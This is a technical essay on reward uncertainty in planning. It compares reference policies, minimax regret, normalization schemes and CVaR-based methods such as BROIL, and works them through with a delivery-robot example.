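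Another result from Anderson and Zachary suggests that we can't easily fix this. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule minimizes some continuous, nondecreasing function of an option's regrets. If the payoffs of a third option never affect how the rule orders two others, the rule is equivalent to maximizing expected payoff under some fixed probabilities. Subtracting a reference's return meets this condition for every third option except the reference.

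### Dependence on the menu or on the reference

Regret entered decision theory as a response to the pessimism of max-min. As Manski recounts, Savage called max-min "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 and complained that it can make evidence useless. For example, the max-min choice between two medical treatments does not depend on the results of a randomized trial, while in common trial designs minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average outcome. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, note that Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it.

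Chernoff objected in 1954 that minimax regret lets the presence of an undesirable option influence the choice among the others. He considered this a very serious defect, though Manski observes that Chernoff gave no further argument. Sen later replied that we can't judge axioms forbidding such influence without looking at the context of the decision. Manski replies that violating such an axiom matters only if it lowers welfare, and that a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. This is a fair defense of minimax regret, but it doesn't favor minimax regret over a reference policy, because a unique max-min gain choice is never dominated either.

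A better argument for menu dependence is that the menu contains relevant information. If r2 is true, the detour would earn 8, so a robot on the road earns 4 less than it could. Before the detour was available, no option would have earned more than the road. This difference should matter to someone who wants a guarantee about how far the outcome can be from the best possible one. Adding an option that is never strictly best under any hypothesis also doesn't change the regret of existing options, since every J*(r) stays the same. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a condition of this kind in its axioms for minimax regret. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats failures of independence as the behavioral sign of ambiguity, the kind of uncertainty that a person can't express as probabilities.

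Dependence on a reference is easier to see and control because it comes from one deliberately chosen policy, and adding absurd options doesn't change how the others rank. But the choice of reference can determine the whole outcome, as it did in the robot's first table. The guarantee also doesn't measure how much better the agent could have done.

For an agent that meets something unfamiliar, the more serious problem with regret seems to be that it compares each policy with the best one available under each hypothesis. Suppose a path through the lava in Lavaland is worth 10 more than going around under one hypothesis and 10 less under another. Going around has regrets of 10 and 0, and going through has regrets of 0 and 10. Minimax regret ranks the two routes equally, and if randomization is allowed, it selects each with probability 1/2, because missing a gain of 10 counts the same as losing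 10. With normalization by a reference policy that goes around, going through has a lowest gain of −10, so the agent goes around. Regret makes more sense when a missed opportunity is as bad as an equal loss, or when nobody has a policy worth using as a reference.

### Computing regret when rewards are uncertain

For a finite list of hypotheses, the linear program of Syed and colleagues also solves the minimax regret problem if we replace each J(π_ref; rᵢ) with J*(rᵢ). But to find J*(rᵢ), the agent has to compute an optimal policy for every hypothesis. With a reference policy and linear rewards, it can compute every J(π_ref; rᵢ) from one vector of feature counts.

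The difference is larger when the hypotheses form a continuous region. Regan and Boutilier considered a user who can't state exact rewards but can give limits on them, so that the true reward r lies in a region R defined by linear inequalities. In their notation f and g are policies, represented by their occupancy measures, and the problem is:

min over f of max over g and r in R of [ r·g − r·f ]

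Minimax regret resembles a game in which the agent picks f and an adversary then picks both the true reward and a policy to compare with f. If the agent can keep its maximum regret to δ, no policy can outperform f by more than δ, whatever the true reward is.

The adversary's problem is the hard part because the adversary chooses the reward r and the rival policy g together, and their product makes the problem nonconvex. Finding the worst reward for a fixed rival is a linear program, and finding the best rival for a fixed reward is ordinary planning. The agent also can't solve the problem one time step at a time, because the adversary could then use a different reward function at each step. If we replace g with a fixed reference policy, only the linear program for r remains.

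Regan and Boutilier's algorithm starts with a short list of pairs, each consisting of a reward function and a rival policy. It finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret against the list, then looks for the pair that gives this policy the most regret. If that pair gives more regret than every pair on the list, the algorithm adds it and repeats. Each search requires solving an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, so the exact method is practical only for small problems. A follow-up paper, *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010), cites a proof by Xu and Mannor that the problem is NP-hard.

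The follow-up speeds up the search by listing in advance all policies that are optimal for at least one reward function in R, since one of these is always a best choice of rival for the adversary. The length of the list depends mostly on how many parameters the reward function has. In random problems with 64 states, the average length grew from about 2 policies with two parameters to 6,116 with eight, and the average time to compile the list grew from about a second to more than 22 hours.

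A partial list of policies is often enough. If leaving out some policies lowers the best achievable return by at most ε under any reward function, the resulting policy's worst regret is within 2ε of the minimum. In problems with 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) presents a method whose running time grows only linearly with the length of the list. On one group of test problems, with 64 states, four reward parameters and about 10,700 policies on the full list, an approximate version used about 840 policies and got within 1% of the minimax regret in 33 seconds on average.

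Unlike the worst gain over a reference, the worst regret is an upper limit on what the agent could gain by learning the true reward, so it indicates whether more questions are worthwhile. Regan and Boutilier tested this with a simulated user who answered questions of the form "is this reward at least b?". They chose questions about rewards that were still uncertain and that mattered to the current policy or its rival. In problems with 50 unknown rewards, the agent found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, although the reward intervals still had 68% of their original combined width.

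In a larger test, an agent divided computing resources between two servers. Its regret was almost zero after it had asked about only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs, while questions based on max-min planning covered 68% of them. The simulated user always answered correctly, which real people may not do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) combined the two ideas by asking people to compare an agent's behavior with a reference policy's, with the option of comparing other policies that might still be optimal.

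### A soft version in inverse reward design

One of the offsets that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried for max-min planning turns out to be close to J*(r). For each sampled weight vector w they subtracted

c(w) = log Σ exp(w·φ(ξ))

where ξ is a trajectory, φ(ξ) is its total features, and the sum runs over all trajectories (they wrote it as an integral). This is the logarithm of the normalizer in a standard model of behavior, the maximum entropy model, in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The score w·φ(ξ) − c(w) is therefore the log-probability of the trajectory under w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the offset loosely as controlling for the total amount of reward available.

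The connection with regret comes from a standard inequality. With N trajectories, the sum is at least its largest term and at most N times that term, so

max over ξ of w·φ(ξ) ≤ c(w) ≤ max over ξ of w·φ(ξ) + log N

The offset is thus a soft maximum, and the score is the negative of a softened regret. If the robot's road, shortcut and wait are the only three trajectories, the offsets are 9.01, 4.02 and −13.95, compared with best returns of 9, 4 and −14. The lowest scores are −6.05 for the road, −5.02 for the shortcut and −9.01 for waiting, so max-min planning chooses the shortcut, as minimax regret does. The offset also depends on which trajectories are available, as regret does. Adding the detour raises the second offset to 8.02 and changes the choice to the road.

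The approximation is this close because the returns differ by several units. If we divided all rewards by 1,000, the exponentials would be nearly equal, and c(w) would be close to log N plus the average return over all trajectories. Since log N is the same for every hypothesis, the planner would in effect subtract the return of an agent that picks trajectories uniformly at random. So the scale of the rewards determines whether the offset behaves more like the return of an optimal policy or that of a random one.

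The offset also depends on how many good trajectories there are. If 10,000 trajectories tie for the best return and the rest are much worse, c(w) exceeds that return by log 10,000, or about 9.2. An optimal trajectory therefore scores about −9.2 under that hypothesis, but near 0 under a hypothesis with only one good trajectory. As a result, the hypothesis with many good trajectories may become binding even for a policy that has no regret under it.

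## How the choice of reference decides which hypotheses dominate

A policy's gain under a hypothesis is the reference's regret minus the policy's own, so the gain is negative whenever the policy has more regret than the reference. The binding hypotheses therefore tend to be the ones under which the reference already does well, because the policy can have only a little regret there before its gain turns negative.

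We can check this on the delivery robot by using each of its three routes as the reference and deleting hypotheses from its list.

| Reference | Optimal under | Choice with all three hypotheses | Choice without the hypothesis in column two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | r2 | Road | Shortcut, with a gain of at least 3 |
| Shortcut | r1 | Shortcut | Wait, with a gain of at least 1 |
| Wait | r3 | Wait | Road, with a gain of at least 4 |

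In every row, deleting either of the other two hypotheses doesn't change the result. In effect, r2 determines the result when the road is the reference, and r3 determines it when waiting is the reference.

This can happen even when the reference isn't sensible. The detour from the previous section has returns of −20, 8 and −40 under r1, r2 and r3. It is the best route under r2, so if it is the reference, every other route has a negative gain under r2 and the robot takes the detour. The road would have earned 24 more under r1 and 20 more under r3, but large gains under some hypotheses can't make up for a small loss under another.

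A reference that is bad under every hypothesis causes a different problem. Suppose the reference wanders about on the unknown terrain, with returns of 2, −12 and −25. The gains are:

| Policy | r1 | r2 | r3 | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 7 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Wait | −2 | 12 | 11 | −2 |

The robot takes the shortcut, which has a guaranteed gain of 7 over the reference policy, wandering. But if the terrain is harmful, the shortcut earns −1, while the road would have earned 4. Wandering spends so much time on the terrain that it does very badly under r2, the only hypothesis in which the terrain is harmful. All three routes are therefore large improvements on wandering under r2, so r2 has no influence on the choice.

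Feature counts explain both cases. The gain is w·(μ(π) − μ(π_ref)), so uncertainty about a weight affects a policy only to the extent that the policy's count for that feature differs from the reference's. If the reference never enters the unknown terrain, the uncertainty applies to every cell of it that a policy crosses. If the reference crosses six cells, a policy that crosses two has an advantage under every hypothesis in which the terrain is harmful.

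### Staying put

The simplest reference that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered is the initial state. They set its features to zero, which gives it the same value under every hypothesis. When the reward estimates vary widely, the robot then tries to stay where it is.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the usual reason for trusting such a default, which is that people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves. Beyond the task, a designer therefore mainly has to specify what the agent shouldn't disturb. Impact regularizers penalize an agent for moving the world away from a baseline, typically what would happen if the agent did nothing. Subtracting a reference policy's return is more lenient, because a departure from the reference counts against the agent only if it lowers the return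 under some hypothesis.

Doing nothing isn't always safe, though. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction probably ends in a crash. Inaction would also be a poor reference for this agent, since even a driver that scraped the barrier would improve on it greatly under any sensible hypothesis. An expert could design a safe baseline, but Lindner and colleagues note that this takes time and isn't always feasible.

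The status quo may also be harmful. Suppose a robot starts in a room with a gas leak, and one of its hypotheses gives no weight to leaks and a penalty to every movement. Standing still is the only optimal policy under that hypothesis, so a robot that uses inaction as its reference will stand still, no matter how bad the leak is under the other hypotheses.

It also matters what we mean by doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) draws the line between benefit and harm at the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. In its example, a 48 × 48 grid, past human activity has brought the state close to a good cell and continued activity brings it closer. With one choice of parameters, the expected value without the agent is about 7.8. The quality of the starting state accounts for about 4.1 of this, and later improvements for the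 other 3.7. An agent that kept the world in its starting state would match an initial-state reference exactly, but people would lose almost half of the value they would have had without it.

The value without an agent seems the better standard for harm, but using it as the reference loses the guarantee that the best worst-case gain is at least 0. That guarantee requires that the agent be able to do what the reference does, and an agent that is already present can't choose never to have been deployed. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent's mere presence can influence the environment. If that influence is bad under some hypothesis, every available policy may have a negative gain.

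### Behavior from training or from a person

Using training feature counts as the reference makes the agent's default the features it would have produced by pursuing the proxy in the training environment. This assumes that the proxy worked well in training, as inverse reward design already does. In Lavaland the training counts contain no lava, so the reference's return does not depend on the lava weight. Subtracting that return therefore leaves all the uncertainty about lava in the gain of a route that crosses it, and the hypotheses that heavily penalize lava are binding for that route.

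The training counts are less useful as a reference if the new environment requires different behavior. A robot trained to stay on dirt paths may end up somewhere with no dirt, where no policy can produce those counts. The reference would also include any bad behavior that the designer failed to notice in training.

A human demonstrator can set a higher standard if they are careful about everything that matters. Suppose a gardener shows a robot how to cross a garden and steps on four flower-bed cells. A route that steps on three then has an advantage over the gardener's under every hypothesis that values flowers. If that route is also quicker than going around, the robot has no reason to avoid the flowers. If the robot also inferred its hypotheses from the gardener's walk, it has probably concluded that flowers matter little, so the gardener's carelessness affects both the hypotheses and the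 zero point.

### Random behavior and the extremes

A random policy is an attractive reference because it needs no demonstrator and is seldom the best policy under any one hypothesis. But it can still be optimal under a weighted average of the hypotheses, and then no policy can guarantee an improvement over it. This is true of any random mixture of the delivery robot's three routes.

The larger problem is that the standard set by a random policy depends on the environment, which is why Marklund and colleagues reject random actions as a reference value. They consider an agent that acts at random in Minecraft. It would hardly affect a city that someone had built there, so the value would be only slightly lower than with no agent. In an environment where random actions do great damage, the same reference would set a very low standard.

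*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) found a similar dependence on the reference policy when inferring rewards. The method interprets an expert's actions relative to this policy, and the experiment compared a uniformly random reference with a state-dependent Gaussian one. Which reference performed better varied by task.

We could also set each hypothesis's zero at the best or worst return any policy can get under it. Using the best return gives regret. If we use the worst return, no policy can have a negative score, and the delivery robot's three routes tie at 0 because each is the worst route under one hypothesis. Marklund and colleagues object to worst-case values for a different reason. Such a value is what a capable and malicious agent would achieve, but people usually worry that a misaligned AI will do damage as a byproduct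 of some other goal.

### The comparison in inverse reward design

Before running their main Lavaland experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three of these options for setting the zero: the initial state, the training feature counts, and the log-normalizer c(w), which is close to the best return when rewards are large. They combined each offset with a worst case taken either once per trajectory or separately at every time step. They tested all six combinations with two sets of features, one in which lava was new and one in which two sensors disagreed about it.

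Taking the worst case at every step made the biggest difference, but the choice of offset also had a substantial effect, and training feature counts were the best offset. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the success of training feature counts to the similarity between the training and test maps. The test maps contain a new type of cell, but the robot can usually still find a path that resembles those available in training. They expect the right choice of offset to be "situational" and leave the question for future work.

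This comparison was preliminary and used one small domain, which favored the training counts because about 95% of each test map was the same dirt and grass as in training. Every condition also used some offset, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse the robot would have done without one, using the zeros that came from the feature encoding.

The step-by-step version also lacks the guarantee from the earlier section. Suppose one hypothesis gives 1 for each step on dirt and 0 for each step on grass, another does the reverse, and the reference spends one step on each. Its average reward per step is 1/2 under both hypotheses. If we subtract that average at every step, the dirt step scores 1/2 under the first hypothesis and −1/2 under the second, so its worst case is −1/2. The grass step has the same worst case. Adding the two gives the reference a score of −1 against itself, although its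 gain over the whole trajectory is 0 under both hypotheses.

A policy with a nonnegative step-by-step score does at least as well as the reference under every hypothesis, because the sum of the lowest scores at each step can't exceed the lowest total under any hypothesis. But such a policy may not exist, so the robot in the main experiment lost the guarantee that it could always match its reference.

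### A demonstrator as the reference

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik tested the effect of subtracting a demonstrator's return. Their method, BROIL, replaces the single worst hypothesis with an average over the worst few percent, which is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It maximizes

λ · (average score) + (1 − λ) · (CVaR of the score)

where the averages are over samples from the posterior. The score under each hypothesis is either the policy's return (the absolute objective) or its gain over the demonstrator (the relative objective). At λ = 1 the agent maximizes expected reward, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. A parameter α sets how many of these there are. With α = 0.95 and 2,000 equally likely samples, CVaR is the average over the worst 100.

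The experiment used the grid mentioned earlier, where the demonstrator had stayed on white cells and avoided red ones. Both colors had unknown costs, and the exit was in the bottom right corner. The single demonstration gave some evidence that red was worse than white, but didn't show how much worse. The agent also had no example of what to do in the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crossed red cells.

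Brown, Niekum and Petrik drew 2,000 samples from the posterior and set α to 0.95. At λ = 0, the absolute objective produced a policy that took a shortcut through a red cell on the far right, while the relative objective produced one that avoided red cells completely. As λ increased, the relative policy took shortcuts more readily, and at λ = 1 it went through red cells.

Suppose the long way around takes six steps on white, and the shortcut takes three steps on white and one on red. The demonstrator also took six steps on white. Under hypothesis A, each step on white gives a reward of −10 and each step on red gives −11. Under hypothesis B, the rewards are −1 for white and −20 for red.

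| Policy | Return under A | Return under B | Lowest | Gain under A | Gain under B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | −60 | −6 | −60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | −41 | −23 | −41 | 19 | −17 | −17 |

With raw returns, hypothesis A is binding for both routes. Every step carries a large penalty under A, so the agent takes the shorter route. The demonstrator incurred the same large penalty on white cells, so subtracting its return removes that penalty. Under B, the demonstrator incurred very little penalty, so subtracting its return leaves the red cell's penalty in place. Hypothesis B is now binding for the shorter route, and the agent takes the longer one.

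The 2,000 samples showed the same pattern. Brown, Niekum and Petrik explain that the absolute policy had to account for samples that penalized white heavily and red only slightly more. With the demonstrator as the reference, the samples that penalized red very heavily became the risky ones.

They evaluated both policies across the posterior without assuming any particular true reward. The relative policy had better worst cases when they measured performance against the demonstrator, and the absolute policy had a flatter spread of raw returns, so each did well on the measure it was optimized for. The experiment shows that the reference can change what a cautious agent does, but it doesn't show which of the two behaviors the demonstrator would have wanted.

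Raw returns can be the right choice if zero means the same thing under every hypothesis. In another experiment, a factory had to decide when to replace aging machine parts, and the costs of replacing them and of leaving them alone were both uncertain. Brown, Niekum and Petrik used the absolute objective because there was no demonstrator. The policy for λ = 1 never replaced any parts, because that cost less on average. The policy for λ = 0 always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes replaced them earlier, to avoid rare but very high costs. A cost of zero means the same thing under all of these hypotheses, so the comparison doesn't depend on an arbitrary constant.

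### How averaging loosens the zero-gain result

The choice of reference affects only the CVaR part of BROIL's objective. The demonstrator's average return over the posterior is a fixed number, so subtracting it from every policy's average return doesn't change how the policies rank. But the demonstrator's return under each hypothesis helps determine which samples are among the worst 100.

The choice of reference matters because the agent is uncertain about the reward itself. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) calculates CVaR under one fixed reward function, where the risk comes from how events turn out. A fixed reference trajectory then has a single return, and subtracting it shifts every policy's CVaR by the same amount, so the choice of reference doesn't affect which policy is best.

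Under max-min planning, one hypothesis that makes the reference the only optimal policy is enough to keep the agent on the reference policy. CVaR relaxes this by averaging over the worst samples, here the worst 100 of 2,000. Suppose a policy loses 1 under 10 samples and gains 1 under the other 1,990. Its worst case is −1, so a max-min agent would stay with the reference. Its worst 100 samples are 10 losses and 90 gains, which average 0.8, so an agent that maximizes CVaR would switch. The average stays positive as long as the policy loses under fewer than 50 samples.

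If the policy loses 1 under 200 samples instead, all of the worst 100 are losses, so its CVaR is −1. Its average gain is still 0.8, so its overall score is 0.8λ − (1 − λ), or 1.8λ − 1. This beats the reference's score of 0 when λ is above about 0.56. With a large enough mixing weight λ, an agent can accept losses that CVaR alone would rule out.

A weaker form of the zero-gain result holds at λ = 0. A policy's gain under each sample can't exceed the reference's regret there, so its average gain over its worst 100 samples can't exceed the average of the reference's 100 smallest regrets. If the reference is optimal under at least 100 samples, which is 5% of the posterior, the best possible CVaR is 0. In the earlier result, a single such hypothesis was enough to rule out an improvement.

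Whether the demonstrator reaches that share depends partly on the inference method's parameter for how competent people are. Brown, Niekum and Petrik set this parameter low enough to allow for occasional mistakes, and their absolute policy differed from the demonstration in one cell. When they raised it, the policy matched all of the demonstrator's actions. A high setting concentrates the posterior on hypotheses under which the demonstrator is close to optimal. These hypotheses have the smallest allowance, so a high setting makes it harder for an agent to guarantee an improvement on the demonstrator.

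The agent also gives up some protection by using BROIL instead of max-min planning, which does at least as well as the reference under every hypothesis. If the agent can match the demonstrator's feature counts, BROIL's policy has a score of at least 0. Since CVaR never exceeds the overall average, the policy's gain over the demonstrator, averaged over the posterior, is then also at least 0. But the policy may do worse than the demonstrator under some hypotheses, and one of those could be true.

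### Larger tasks and later tests

BROIL solved a grid with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop, but it needs a finite list of states and actions and a known model of the environment. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended it to continuous tasks with unknown dynamics. The extended method, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the recorded trajectories under every hypothesis, and finds the worst-scoring few percent of hypotheses. It then makes actions that score well more likely, giving extra weight to the worst-scoring hypotheses. Since all hypotheses are scored on the same trajectories, this requires no more experience than ordinary training.

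In one test, a simulated robot had to collect trash in a white area without straying into the gray border. It learned its hypotheses from three comparisons between demonstrations. PG-BROIL averaged 8.4 pieces of trash and 0.1 steps in the gray area per episode. None of five other methods averaged more than 3.4 pieces. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL averaged a score of 23.9, and no other method did better than 1.7. Javed and colleagues reported the best setting of λ for each task. They also found that training could become unstable when λ was close to 0. In a navigation task, the policy for λ = 0 had a worse average return and a worse CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2.

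These experiments used raw returns, and Javed and colleagues derived the demonstrator-relative version only in an appendix, so the results support hedging across several hypotheses rather than subtracting a reference. A reference might matter in the trash task, because two of its three features indicate whether the robot is in the white or the gray area. If the robot is always in one or the other, adding 0.1 to both features' weights adds 10 to the return of every 100-step episode. This doesn't change any preferences, but it can move a hypothesis out of the worst few percent.

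Other researchers have tested cautious planning without a reference. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) used a ground robot in a simulated village with grass, asphalt and mud. When the demonstrations left a terrain's weight too uncertain, the researchers used the lowest candidate value; otherwise, they used the average. The robot completely avoided the dangerous terrain in two of three scenarios. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* compared worst-case rewards with a penalty on variance. In the paper's illustrated example, both methods kept the agent close to its starting point, by different routes.

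In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent could cross a tile with an unknown reward or go around it. Using average rewards, it valued crossing at 8.0 and going around at 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations to account for uncertainty lowered the value of crossing to 2.7, and the agent went around. Its estimates of all the other rewards were almost exact, so its hypotheses did not differ much in their zero points, which is the kind of difference a reference removes.

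A poor reference policy matters less when its return isn't used as the zero point for any hypothesis. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed their reward-repair method for settings with no high-performing reference policy. Their reference only provides behavior for people to compare with the agent's, so a poor one doesn't lower the standard the agent has to meet.

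## Rescaling as well as shifting

Subtracting the reference policy's return gives all hypotheses a common zero, but each hypothesis still has its own unit. Suppose the delivery robot can take either the fast road or a bridge. The fast road gains 1 over the ordinary road under every hypothesis, while the bridge gains 4 under r1 and r3 but only 0.5 under r2.

| Policy | r1 | r2 | r3 | Lowest gain | r2 × 10 | Lowest gain after the change |
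|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Bridge | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |

Max-min planning picks the fast road. Multiplying r2 by 10 doesn't change any preferences, but it makes max-min planning switch to the bridge (the switch occurs at a factor of 2).

Rescaling preserves the guarantee of doing at least as well as the reference policy, because the gains keep their signs. The units only affect which policy the robot picks among those that meet the guarantee.

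Methods that average over hypotheses are less protected against rescaling. For an agent that maximizes expected reward, multiplying a hypothesis by 10 has the same effect as making it 10 times as likely relative to the others. Averaging over the worst few percent has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, a policy that lost 1 under 10 of 2,000 samples and gained 1 under the rest averaged 0.8 over its worst 100 samples. If we multiply those 10 hypotheses by 10, the average drops to −0.1 and the agent goes back to the reference policy.

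### Dividing by the reference policy's return

The simplest unit is the reference policy's own return, which makes the score J(π; r) / J(π_ref; r). Multiplying r by 10 multiplies both returns by 10, so the factor cancels. The reference policy scores 1 under every hypothesis.

Dividing by the reference return fails when returns are negative. With the road as the reference, the shortcut scores −17/−20 = 0.85 under r3 and waiting scores −14/−20 = 0.7, so both look worse than the road although they are better. If waiting is the reference, we have to divide by zero under r1 and r2.

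Dividing by the absolute value of the reference's return prevents the reversal. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a test suite of Atari games, tried this to compare scores across games, with a random agent as the reference. In Freeway the random agent scores close to 0, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 became normalized scores in the thousands. In Asteroids no learning agent had a normalized score above 1. A worst-case objective over games would hardly ever depend on Freeway, simply because random play earns almost nothing there.

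The paper also points out that adding a constant to the raw scores changes these normalized ones. Adding 19 to r3, for example, changes the road's return to −1 and the shortcut's to 2. The shortcut's lead over the road is then 3 times the absolute value of the reference's return, up from 0.15 times. Dividing by the return therefore makes the scores depend again on the arbitrary constant that subtraction removed.

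The ratio is sound when all returns are positive and zero means the same thing under every hypothesis, as it does for a seller's revenue. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2024) studies a seller who knows little about what buyers will pay. One criterion maximizes the worst-case ratio of the seller's revenue to the most a fully informed seller could have earned. This ratio divides by an optimum instead of a reference policy's return, but it needs the same two conditions.

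Even then, it matters whether we divide or subtract. When the seller knows the average and the maximum of what buyers would pay, the pricing rule with the best worst-case ratio can achieve as little as 68% of the best achievable worst-case revenue. The rule that minimizes worst-case regret can achieve as little as 44% of the best achievable worst-case ratio. Anunrojwong and colleagues found a compromise rule that reaches at least 92% of the best result on all three measures: revenue, regret and ratio. When the seller knows the median instead of the average, the best compromise guarantees only 61%.

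### Dividing the gain by the gap to the optimum

A more careful method is to subtract the reference's return first, and then divide by the most that any policy could have gained:

[J(π; r) − J(π_ref; r)] / [J*(r) − J(π_ref; r)]

Rescaling divides a policy's improvement over the reference policy by the reference's regret, which is the gap between the optimal return and the reference's return. The reference then scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1. Constants added to the return cancel within both the numerator and the denominator, and units cancel in the division.

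If the only options are the road, the shortcut and waiting, the road's gaps are 5, 0 and 6. The ratio is then undefined under r2, the hypothesis that kept the robot on the road. If a programmer handles the error by skipping r2, the shortcut's lowest score is 0.5 and the robot crosses the unknown terrain. If the programmer records a 0 instead, the shortcut ties with the road despite losing 5 under r2.

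Gaps close to zero are also a problem. Suppose the best return under r2 is 4.01, so the road's gap is 0.01. A route that earns 3.99 under r2 then scores −1, the same as a route that loses 5 under r1. Hypotheses under which the reference does well already tend to be binding, and dividing by a small gap makes this worse.

Economists have used this ratio in bargaining problems since 1975. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, describe the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which starts from the outcome the parties get if they fail to agree. It gives every party the same fraction β of the largest gain that party could have had, and makes β as large as possible. Exactly equal fractions may not be feasible, so Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, maximize the smallest fraction.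 With hypotheses in place of parties, this is max-min planning on the gap ratio. Binois and colleagues caution that the result depends strongly on the starting outcome, which here is the reference policy.

We can avoid dividing by zero by finding the largest β for which some policy gains at least β times the gap under every hypothesis. When the gap under a hypothesis is 0, this only requires that the policy lose nothing under that hypothesis. The robot then stays on the road, because the shortcut and waiting both lose under r2.

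This version could also break some of the ties that subtraction leaves. In Syed and colleagues' driving test, the expert was already optimal on speed, so matching that speed would become a constraint and the other features would determine the choice.

Now suppose the robot can also take the fast road or the bridge. The gaps become 5, 1 and 6:

| Policy | r1 | r2 | r3 | Lowest ratio | Lowest ratio if the detour is available |
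|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 0.2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Bridge | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

The robot takes the bridge, and multiplying r2 by 10 no longer changes that. But the choice now depends on which routes are available, as it does with minimax regret. Adding the detour, which earns 8 under r2, raises the gap under r2 from 1 to 4. The bridge's lowest ratio then falls to 0.13, and the robot switches to the fast road.

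*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists the same trade-off among bargaining rules. Maximizing the smaller of two players' gains, which corresponds to our subtraction, ignores irrelevant options but depends on the units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't depend on the units, but irrelevant options can change it. Nash's rule avoids both problems by maximizing the product of the gains. The product is 1 for the fast road and 8 for the bridge, and multiplying r2 by 10 multiplies both by 10, so the bridge's product is still larger.

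Nash's rule lets a large gain under one hypothesis make up for a tiny one under another, though, so it isn't a worst-case rule. It also has to exclude policies with losses, since two losses multiply to a positive number. If the reference policy is optimal under some hypothesis, every remaining policy has a product of 0. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the decision between multiplying gains and equalizing normalized ones as a choice of axiom, which better optimization won't settle.

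### A second policy in place of the optimum

Finding J*(r) for every hypothesis takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use the score of a second fixed agent instead. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) gives the general formula for Atari games, which maps one baseline score, usually a random agent's, to 0 and another, usually a human's, to 1.

The gaps can still be very uneven. *Atari-5* (2022) lists Double Dunk scores of −18.55 for the random agent and −16.4 for the average human, a gap of 2.15 points. In Asteroids the gap is about 46,670 points, so one more point in Double Dunk counts as much as 21,700 more in Asteroids.

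With a second reference policy and linear rewards, the agent needs only two vectors of feature counts, and new options don't affect the gap. But the second policy has to be better than the first under every hypothesis. Suppose the road is the reference for 0 and the shortcut is the reference for 1. Under r2, the shortcut's gain and the gap are both −5. Dividing the gain by the gap gives the shortcut a score of 1 under r2 as well, so the robot takes it.

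The same difficulty arises in weak-to-strong generalization, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered", which is the strong model's improvement over the weak one divided by the improvement it would make with correct labels. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that this measure is invalid when the weak model outperforms the strong model trained on correct labels. For one pair of models, the paper leaves the measure blank on two of four tests.

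### Relative and proportional regret

Minimax regret also has a unit problem. As Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, points out, a policy with a regret of 1 under a reward function has a regret of 10 if we multiply that function by 10. Turner compares two ways to fix this:

relative regret = [J*(r) − J(π; r)] / J*(r)

proportional regret = [J*(r) − J(π; r)] / [J*(r) − J_min(r)]

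where J_min(r) is the worst return any policy can get. Relative regret, which Turner credits to a 1997 paper by Inuiguchi and Sakawa, doesn't depend on the unit but does depend on the zero. Under r3, where the best return is −14, the road has a relative regret of 6/−14, or −0.43. It appears to do better than the optimal policy, which scores 0.

Proportional regret does not depend on the reward's unit or zero point. It is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. If the best and worst returns are equal, Turner sets it to 0. This is harmless because all policies are then equally good. Setting regret to 0 when the optimal and reference returns are equal can hide large losses, because other policies may still do much worse.

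The robot's three original routes all have a largest proportional regret of 1, because each is the worst route under one hypothesis. If the robot can randomize, it can reduce this to a minimum of 0.54 by taking the road with probability 0.40, taking the shortcut with probability 0.28 and waiting with probability 0.32.

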